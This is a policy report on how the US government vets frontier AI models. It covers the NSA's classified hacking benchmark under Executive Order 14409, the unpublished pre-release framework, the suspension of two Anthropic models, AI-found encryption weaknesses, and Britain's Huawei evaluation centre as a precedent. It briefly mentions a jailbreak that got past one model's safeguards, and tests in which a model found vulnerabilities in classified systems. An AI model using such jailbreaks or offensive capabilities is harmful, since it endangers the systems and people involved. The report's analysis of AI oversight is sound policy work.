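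Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Supporters think the move might bring CAISI more attention and money. It could also make agencies more likely to share classified knowledge, since an order from the White House is harder to ignore than an invitation from NIST.

It would also weaken the separation that makes borrowing attractive to developers. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. He will therefore hold both roles whenever CAISI decides whether to accept an NSA estimate that would hold back an American model.

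## The NSA's classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

An agency can also keep its knowledge secret and test the models itself. On June 2, 2026, President Trump chose this approach for assessing models' hacking ability when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026, in the Federal Register). A developer gives the government access to a model, officials run a classified test on it, and the NSA's director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model," one whose hacking ability is above a classified threshold.

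### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order required the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director) to "develop and maintain" a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced hacking abilities. They had 60 days to set it up. The NSA's director determines the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others at the Pentagon. The three officials had to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, when they built the benchmark, but the order does not list the department among those the NSA's director consults about the threshold.

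The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- help officials choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

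The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Section 3(c) bars using any of this as authority for a mandatory license or permit. Section 5 bars lawsuits based on the order, so a developer cannot use the order to challenge a designation in court.

The wording leaves some doubt about who judges each model. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, but the order doesn't specify who compares a particular model with it. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the director both jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. Thirty days may also be too short to find the risks, and collecting sensitive details of many models on government computers would give foreign spies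 a new target.

### A verdict in exchange for a model

In an earlier example, a foreign military unit hid from monitoring software by loading an outdated driver. The NSA could build a simulated network in which the monitoring software fails for the same reason, run a developer's model on it, and count how often the model gets through. The NSA would tell the developer only "covered" or "not covered," so the unit's technique would affect the result without anyone at the company learning it.

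The NSA can therefore use secrets that it could never put in a tear-line report. CAISI's classified tests could do the same, but only with secrets that an agency had agreed to share. The NSA also keeps its experts and simulated networks from one test to the next, so it can test models months apart under the same conditions. The tasks are unlikely to enter a model's training data because they never leave classified computers.

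The developer's engineers know best how to get good performance out of the model, but they can't see the tasks. Suppose the threshold is a score of 40 percent. The NSA's testers get 35 percent from a model, while the developer's engineers could have got 50 percent by giving it better tools and more attempts. The NSA would treat the model as not covered when it should have been, and the developer would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Company engineers with security clearances could help the NSA run the test, though the order does not provide for that.

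A verdict alone also doesn't improve the developer's own tests. If the company wrongly believes that attackers need 100 hours for a stage that takes them 50, it will still believe this when it tests its next model.

As a partial remedy, the order directs officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate." How much this helps depends on what they share.

| What the NSA might share | What the developer could do with it | What it might reveal |
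|---|---|---|
| "Covered" or "not covered" | Add general safeguards | Roughly where the threshold is, after several models |
| A score for each stage of an attack | Strengthen the safeguards for the worst stages | Which stages the NSA tests |
| A description of the test that leaves out the secret technique | Correct its own simulated network | Which defenses the NSA thinks are weak |
| The tasks themselves | Repeat the test and dispute the result | The tradecraft |

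Sharing scores for each stage of an attack looks like the best compromise between usefulness and secrecy, because evaluators already use published lists of stages and foreign hackers would learn little from knowing that the NSA uses them too. A developer that learned its model was unusually good at staying hidden could build more evasion tests of its own. But officials decide what is appropriate to share, and there is no public example of the NSA sharing such an assessment.

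### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official said the White House would not "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

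Officials briefed a group of companies on the framework the next day, and some of it leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, which involves officials from several offices, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

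The framework also limits the access of "employees" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would not only delay sales by a month but also restrict the developer's own work, because AI companies use unreleased models internally. The limit would also address the risk that a model can do damage inside the company before anyone else has it, which many proposals for regulation leave out.

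The framework doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download. As Nolan points out, this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The NSA can't delay the release of open models, but it can download them and run its benchmark to learn what capabilities attackers already have for free. Those results are a good baseline for judging how much a closed American model would add.

The secrecy drew objections from people who otherwise disagree about AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime." Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer models with the government's approval. Semafor reports that more than two dozen groups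 from the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework.

Their case is strong because the benchmark needs more secrecy than the framework. A hacker who read the benchmark could learn which techniques the NSA knows about. The framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and what officials may do with a borrowed model, and most of that should involve no tradecraft.

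### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. The nonprofit's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch is now choosing, without any legislation, which companies may release their products and which customers get early access. The complaint calls this a "secret de facto regulatory regime," according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

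The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages, almost all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had joined the discussion. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

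The government had to describe each record it withheld, and the descriptions are informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes them:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- The only record the government identified about the scheme's legal authority is a draft executive order from May.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, that name the trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

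The 28 messages show that the scheme is in use and that officials began clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government has a fair reason to withhold the names, because it took them from confidential customer lists. Its reason for withholding the framework is harder to understand. It cited the exemption for national security secrets, which covers only properly classified information, but a White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a document. The government also relied on the 2015 information-sharing law, which is meant to protect companies that share threat data. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

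### Access to "all" models

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House wrote on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models," according to PBS. In August, however, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). The deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

The two statements are compatible if the NSA only wants developers to volunteer. But the classified threshold pushes them to volunteer more than they otherwise would. If the threshold were public, a developer could test its own model and skip contacting the NSA if the score was low. Because the threshold is secret, the developer has to ask the NSA whether a model is covered, and a careful developer will ask about every model that might be close. The NSA could then see many models that turn out not to be covered.

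The intelligence agencies' role grew again in the fall, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had announced the task force on October 4. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced that choice, because Clayton oversees the agency.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He does not name the models or his sources, and the count may include the two that Anthropic withdrew in June. If he is right about the others, developers have been accepting decisions that section 3 does not authorize anyone to impose.

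### Anthropic's two models

The June withdrawal shows what can happen when the government acts on a security concern without sharing the facts. It is not evidence about the benchmark, because it happened before the benchmark was due.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. Three days later, on June 12, it received an export control directive to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern.

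Anthropic had to guess the reason. It believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it had reviewed a demonstration. The technique had uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. By this argument, Fable 5 gives no uplift to an attacker who can get the same result from another model.

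The argument is convincing if the demonstration was the government's only evidence. But officials may have known of a broader version of the technique, or of a foreign service that was already using it. Anthropic could not respond to evidence it had not seen. The company had previously received a Top Secret facility clearance, so officials could probably have shown the evidence to someone there, even if that person could only have told colleagues that the danger was real.

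*US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reports that the government allowed both models back and that Anthropic planned to restore access on July 1. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions without having explained them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the danger had passed or the government had been wrong about it, and other developers can't learn much from the episode. They could test their own models for the same weakness if they knew which jailbreak had alarmed the government, or plan for overreaction if they knew that officials had overreacted.

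Anthropic had also let the US government and others test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The testers spent thousands of hours in total and found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. The government may have had a good reason to act on a narrower jailbreak, but Anthropic could not have learned from those tests which jailbreaks the government would act on.

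### Senator Warner's version

At least one secret test result has become public, though the public account of it may be wrong. At a hearing on June 11, the day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner said the model Mythos "broke into" almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

Nobody at the hearing was in a good position to correct him. The session was open, and the notice for the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, three from policy institutes and one from a technology trade association.

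Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account. The official said intelligence agencies had tested Mythos with Anthropic through Project Glasswing, the company's program for using the model to secure important software. According to the official, the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

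The difference matters for a cyber assessment because finding a flaw and building a working attack are separate steps. OpenAI's critical threshold, for example, requires a model to do both without human help. Mythos might have come close to such a threshold if Warner's version is right, but there is no way to tell from the official's version. Neither man said how much access the model started with, how many systems it tried, or how much people helped it.

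Warner may have accurately repeated what Rudd told him, and Rudd may have used "broke into" loosely. Either way, the most alarming public claim about the model's abilities came secondhand, and the correction came from an anonymous source. The NSA could have prevented the confusion with one unclassified sentence, such as "Starting with an ordinary user's account, the model found serious flaws in most of the systems we tested but did not exploit them." It might have been reluctant to confirm even that, because foreign spies would then know that most of the systems had serious flaws.

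Warner may soon be able to get better answers. He is the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026) in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*. Such a law would not oblige the NSA to publish its own findings.

### The NSA or a civilian agency

The case for having the NSA run the benchmark is that it has both technical skill and classified knowledge. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the technical ability and staff to test the best models properly. That overstates its lead, since CAISI also tests advanced models, though it has a small budget and relies on other agencies for classified information. If attackers' real methods matter most, it makes sense for the NSA to run the test, because its staff study those methods every day.

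The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider has the expertise and access to catch a mistake with the NSA's director in both roles. It proposes adding outside assessors while leaving the final decision with cleared federal agencies. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners, because companies hoping to become partners cannot tell whether they qualify.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and its director commands the military's cyber forces. If a borrowed model finds an unknown flaw in common software, the agency can keep the flaw for spying instead of reporting it. The agency may also get to use a covered model before almost anyone else, which gives it a reason to set the threshold for designation low. It has reasons to set it high too, because it defends American government networks and wants other defenders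 to have good tools early. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a borrowed model, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether those limits prevent the NSA from hacking with it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work, "where it can be seen and questioned." The bill would put oversight of advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework. OpenAI has asked for more money and support for CAISI, which could also strengthen the civilian role without taking the classified benchmark away from the NSA.

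Moving the work to a civilian agency would not make it open, however. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems. The Commerce Department, also a civilian agency, issued the June directive, which the government never explained. A civilian evaluator is more open only if it publishes something or answers to somebody who can make it explain itself. It would also need the NSA's secrets to match the NSA's test, and the NSA could refuse to share them.

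A more practical division would have the NSA build and run the classified tests while another body decides what score counts as dangerous. Setting that threshold requires deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful product, and knowledge of tradecraft gives intelligence officers no special skill at that. The other body would still need staff with security clearances to check the NSA's interpretation of a score of, say, 40 percent.

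### How voluntary the scheme is

A developer can refuse to take part, and nothing in section 3 allows the government to punish it for refusing. But section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, so they keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the June directive relied on. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers refuse.

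A developer deciding whether to take part therefore has to consider what might happen if it doesn't. In a hypothetical example, a month's review costs a company $300 million in lost sales, and an order to withdraw the model after release would cost $2 billion. The review is worth the money if it reduces the chance of such an order by more than 15 percentage points (300 ÷ 2,000).

| Chance of withdrawal without a review | Chance after a review | Expected saving | Cheaper choice |
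|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | $400 million | Take part |
| 25% | 20% | $100 million | Refuse |

On these figures, a company that expects the government to be unpredictable has little reason to cooperate with the scheme. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before release and still lost it three days after launch, so a rival might reasonably place itself in the second row. The government would get more cooperation if it promised to restrict a model it had cleared only if it found new evidence and shared that evidence with the developer.

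Officials can also reward developers, because they help choose the trusted partners and so can influence which banks, utilities and software companies get a new model first. A developer with an important customer waiting for approval has a reason to stay on good terms with those officials, who may also ask for things outside the order. For example, the administration has reportedly asked AI companies to pause some encryption-related research, and a developer waiting for a verdict on its next model might find such a request hard to refuse.

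The scheme can therefore give the NSA oversight authority in practice without a licensing law. The agency has the most influence over a developer that believes a favorable verdict will protect it and has much to lose from a bad one. A licensing law would give the NSA more formal power, but it would probably require officials to publish their criteria, explain refusals and defend them in court.

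## The 2026 exchanges between AI companies and the NSA over encryption

In the second half of 2026, AI companies knew that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption protects bank logins, private calls and much of the government's work. The findings were secret, but the NSA, the US government's main code-breaking agency, needed to know about them.

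### From private reports to a public warning

The best first-hand account is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on December 5. The two companies said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, in recent months, while testing unreleased models. They promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected encryption and are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret.

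VandeHei, who does not name his sources, reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

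*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, that Google's had almost stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

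The public heard about the discoveries on December 2. The NSA told the owners of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to speed up their move to newer encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these, together with future quantum computers, posed "a significant threat." The same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat." Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call for newer encryption.

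Many readers struggled to reconcile the two messages. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published papers on a theoretical attack against the newer encryption itself, which outside cryptographers judged impractical. Those papers were unrelated to the secret findings, but people conflated the two, and the price of bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the December 5 statement as part of a coordinated effort by the companies and the administration to calm people.

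### Which encryption is weak

Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. A computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but it can't feasibly recover them from the product. RSA, a widely used method, depends on that problem, and elliptic-curve methods depend on a different one. A large quantum computer could solve both. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should be too hard for quantum computers as well, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has published standards for it.

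The companies said the weaknesses lie in some of the older mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different principles. Anything more specific is inference or hearsay, much of which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that somebody had broken one common elliptic curve. According to Faisal, nobody had broken RSA at its usual key length.

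Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, also suspects elliptic curves. He inferred this from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). If he is right, the guidance gave away part of the secret, since foreign code breakers can read it too. The NSA could hardly avoid this, because people need to know what to replace.

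Cryptographers call encryption "broken" when an attack takes fewer steps than the designers intended, even if nobody could carry out the attack. Suppose the designers wanted an attack to take 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker has a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe the secret findings.

| Steps the best known attack needs | Time on this machine |
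|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸, as designed | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |

A cryptographer could call the encryption broken in the last two rows, but only the kind of break in the last row would endanger anyone's messages. The companies have not explained why they see no immediate threat, but the most likely reason is that their findings resemble the middle row.

The companies' plans support this reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That would be too late if they expected a working attack within weeks, but they would not have moved the date if they thought the weaknesses were harmless.

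There are good reasons to hurry even if the danger is distant. Researchers may improve the attack. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, so a message that must stay secret for 20 years needs protection from attacks that nobody can carry out yet. Some devices also have encryption built into hardware that owners can't update, and replacing those devices takes time. The NSA therefore advised owners to list the encryption they use, prioritize hardware, and buy equipment that can accept new methods later.

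### What moved in each direction

| From | To | What they passed on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | NSA and CAISI | The weaknesses, and how fast their models were improving | The companies and the NSA confirm the disclosure of weaknesses. The rest comes from VandeHei. |
| NSA | AI companies | A judgment of the danger | Officials say they consulted the companies on it. Nobody has disclosed what the NSA contributed. |
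| NSA | AI companies | A request to pause, and later some proposed rules | Anonymous sources |
| NSA and AI companies | The public | A warning without the names of the weak methods | Published |

The public warning resembles a tear-line report, except that the companies had supplied the secret and helped decide what to leave out.

The companies could have made several of these judgments alone. They could check the mathematics, estimate how much computing power an attack would need, and confirm that the post-quantum standards do not share the weakness. They also knew that two laboratories had separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could too. Their statement pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs."

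The NSA could know things that mathematics would not reveal, such as whether a foreign service had already found the weakness, how many encrypted messages that service had stored, and whether it was trying to steal the companies' work. The NSA would also know which classified systems could not be fixed quickly.

The most important question for a cyber assessment is whether somebody had already found the weakness, because that changes the uplift. If a foreign service has used a weakness for years, a model that rediscovers it gives that service nothing, and a pause would give little protection against that service. The model could still help a criminal gang a great deal. If nobody else knows about the weakness, the model's uplift is large for everyone, and the case for restricting the work is much stronger.

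*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but no immediate threat. Whitehouse should know better than most whether it was new, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also breaks codes. But if GCHQ had already been using the weakness, he would be unlikely to disclose it.

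Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, the discovery threatened one of its own sources of intelligence. The agency would then have had a reason unrelated to protecting the public for restricting the findings. The companies could have ruled this out only by taking the NSA's word for it.

Outside experts could have checked the mathematical part of the judgment. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it publicly. NIST (2026) issued a short statement on December 3, but Soghoian complains that it did not name any weak method or seem to address the secret findings.

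### A regulator or a partner

VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" because the agency examines unreleased models and has sometimes slowed them. The comparison is only partly a criticism, and he calls the handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking."

On December 8 the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports." It said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies "while simultaneously advancing research that improves national security," according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Lotz quotes the agency as wanting American technology to develop "at full speed with confidence."

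Neither report quotes the NSA denying that it had asked for a pause. "Full speed" is hard to reconcile with the claim by one of Reuters' sources that Anthropic had lost nearly two months. Officials might think, however, that a pause in one field does not slow technology in general, or that research by a small team the agency monitors still counts as progress.

The joint statement fits the reports of a pause, although the companies did not mention one. They said they were adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to keep the models from helping to develop new attacks on common encryption. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had asked the companies to slow down.

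The same source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be two-thirds of that lead, though the pause covers one field and the estimates concern models' overall abilities. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. Other independent experts and large technology companies also argue that restrictions would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

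A pause could also weaken cyber assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they found the weaknesses through those tests. A company that stops testing won't know whether its next model can help a customer find another weakness. It would have to either block every suspicious request, including those from people trying to repair encryption, or ask the NSA to do the testing.

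The NSA's proposed rules would make the companies more dependent on the agency. According to Reuters' sources, the rules might require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the NSA a "first look" at any significant code-breaking discovery. They would also limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

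A clearance requirement would exclude most of the companies' foreign cryptographers. One source said some foreign researchers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. A small team working closely with the NSA is therefore more likely to produce classified results than a company working alone.

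### Whether the companies could refuse

Nobody has produced a legal order requiring the reported pause, so the companies probably could have legally refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying the government was right to decide "who sees what when." He may well believe this, but his company also needs the government's goodwill.

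The NSA has influence over an AI company because it can affect when a model is released, it chooses how much threat intelligence to share, and it belongs to the Pentagon, which is a large customer. The company could feel pressure to grant an official's request for a favor even if the official mentioned none of this.

The companies and the NSA have influence over each other, since the NSA also wants to use the companies' best models. Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon once and was badly hurt by it. If it agreed to pause its encryption research, it may have found the request reasonable, or it may have decided that it could not risk a second fight.

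The clearest evidence that the request was voluntary would be a company that refused and suffered no consequences, but no such case is public. The NSA could make refusal easier by putting its requests in writing, with an end date and a promise that the answer will not affect contracts or model reviews. It could also show its reasons to an employee with a security clearance at each company, who could at least tell the chief executive whether they included anything the company didn't already know.

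## Independent assessors with clearances

When the NSA judged how dangerous the encryption findings were, independent cryptographers could not check its reasoning. An outside assessor with a clearance might have done so by reading both the agency's secrets and the companies' and giving their own verdict. Britain has tried something similar with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and published the results for years.

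### Huawei's money and GCHQ's vetting

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until the following year, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The worry was that the Chinese state could use flaws in the equipment to intercept or cut off calls. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government to look for such flaws.

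Huawei owned and fully funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), but the center's first duty was to meet GCHQ's requirements. Its staff needed the same level of clearance as British intelligence officers, and GCHQ sponsored their clearances. Recruits worked under supervision until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Some resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. The center's head at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ. The center had 25 employees in 2014 and 39 by the end of 2019.

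Parliament's intelligence committee criticized the center as "self-policing" and wanted GCHQ employees to staff it, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The government refused. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) argued that only Huawei employees could count on full access to the company's products, code and engineers. Huawei had signed nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone else.

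### Guarding the center against its owner

The government instead tried to protect the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters. GCHQ took the lead in choosing the center's senior managers, although Huawei had to agree to each choice. Huawei signed a letter giving the center's head control over spending, hiring and purchasing.

An oversight board began meeting in 2014. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, who later ran the NCSC, chaired it. A Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members came from Huawei, the government, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but if the members disagreed, GCHQ could decide.

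The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check every year whether Huawei was interfering with the center. The first audit found that Huawei's British managers had been setting the bonuses of the center's staff, and that the center's own managers learned the amounts only afterward. Huawei could have used the bonuses to reward staff for finding fewer flaws. The board rated the risk as low, and the center's managers began reviewing the bonuses.

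Later audits found mostly minor problems, though Huawei could have used some of them to obstruct the center's work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei let its letter of authority lapse in December 2020 before renewing it, and that six of the nine pieces of hardware the center requested that year arrived late. The board concluded that the delays had not affected the center's work.

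Every year the auditors checked whether the center was independent of Huawei, but their remit did not include its independence from GCHQ, which reviewed its technical work. The audits also did not cover the quality of the center's testing or whether the whole arrangement made sense.

### Limited assurance

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board still reported that the center had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently controlled. A year later, the board could offer "only limited assurance." It repeated that verdict in its *Annual Report 2019* and explained it in unusual detail.

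The center completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British phone companies. It also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption component, from four releases. The newer one had six, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, Huawei's programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, which made the code look safer than it was.

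The most serious problem was that the center could not confirm that the source code it had read matched the binaries running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning code into binaries was so disorderly. Even a full review of the source code could therefore have left examiners knowing little about the software in use.

Huawei told the board it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The board replied that this was only a proposed budget for unspecified activities. All the board's members, including the Huawei executives, approved the 2019 report.

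Huawei (2019) responded publicly that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors," or hidden ways in, but this went further than the evidence. The NCSC had said only that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects the center found. It could hardly rule out a backdoor in software that it could not match to the code the center had read.

The center later made progress on matching. By the end of 2019 it had verified eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), though the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain this progress.

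### What stayed secret and who decided

The board published its verdicts and much of its reasoning, and it repeatedly said there was no confidential annex. But the full audit reports were confidential, and the board withheld two documents on the center's dealings with Huawei's headquarters as commercially sensitive. The public reports gave examples of bad code but did not describe individual vulnerabilities in enough detail for an attacker to use them.

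Since 2012 the center had normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. This mattered because GCHQ also spies, and Huawei's equipment was in use in about 140 countries. If GCHQ alone had received the findings, it could have kept a flaw for its own use. If a flaw was serious enough to affect the whole country, the center could delay giving Huawei the full details while British companies protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

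GCHQ, mainly through the NCSC, held most of the oversight authority. It sponsored the clearances, led senior appointments, approved the work program and decided which products mattered to national security. The NCSC could also order repairs in extreme cases, and in 2019 it required Huawei to rewrite some badly flawed code. The board could not tell phone companies what to buy.

In July 2020, after the United States had tightened its sanctions on Huawei, ministers decided to remove the company from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The board had no part in the decision. The NCSC had warned that the sanctions would make some of Huawei's new products too hard to assess. The sanctions had also affected the center, because it was part of Huawei's British company. They delayed some of its testing equipment, and in November 2020 Huawei moved the center into a separate subsidiary that was not on the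 sanctions list.

### From base stations to AI models

The Huawei center is good evidence that cleared outsiders can hold a company's secrets and still help produce a damning public report, but much weaker evidence that they can do so with an agency's secrets. GCHQ directed the center's research into testing tools and may have passed on some tradecraft that way, but the published findings are based on Huawei's code.

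| | Huawei's equipment | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Source code, which an expert can read | Weights, which nobody can read like code, so the assessor relies mostly on tests |
| Whether it matches what customers use | Hard to confirm | Easy to confirm for the weights, harder for the safeguards and tools around them |
| How much depends on the attacker | Little: a known flaw needs repair whoever might use it | A lot: uplift depends on what attackers can already do |
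| How often the assessor must repeat the work | At least every two years | With almost every release, often within months |

An assessor can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and compare it with that of the version the developer runs. The Banbury center struggled for years without an equivalent check. Matching weights can still behave differently with new instructions, better tools or weaker safeguards. Such changes may make an assessment of the safeguards outdated, but an assessment of the model without safeguards remains useful.

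Speed is a bigger obstacle. Huawei had 30 days just to deliver source code the center requested, and 12 weeks to deliver hardware. An AI assessor would have to finish the whole assessment within the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409, so it would need cleared staff, a secure building and working tests before the model arrived.

The board could also explain its verdict by reporting how many copies of OpenSSL it had counted. An AI assessor who relied on the secret 50-hour baseline from the earlier example could not publish that baseline. Readers would have to judge the verdict mostly by the assessor's independence, so the rules protecting that independence would matter even more than they did in Banbury.

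### Research centers paid by the Pentagon

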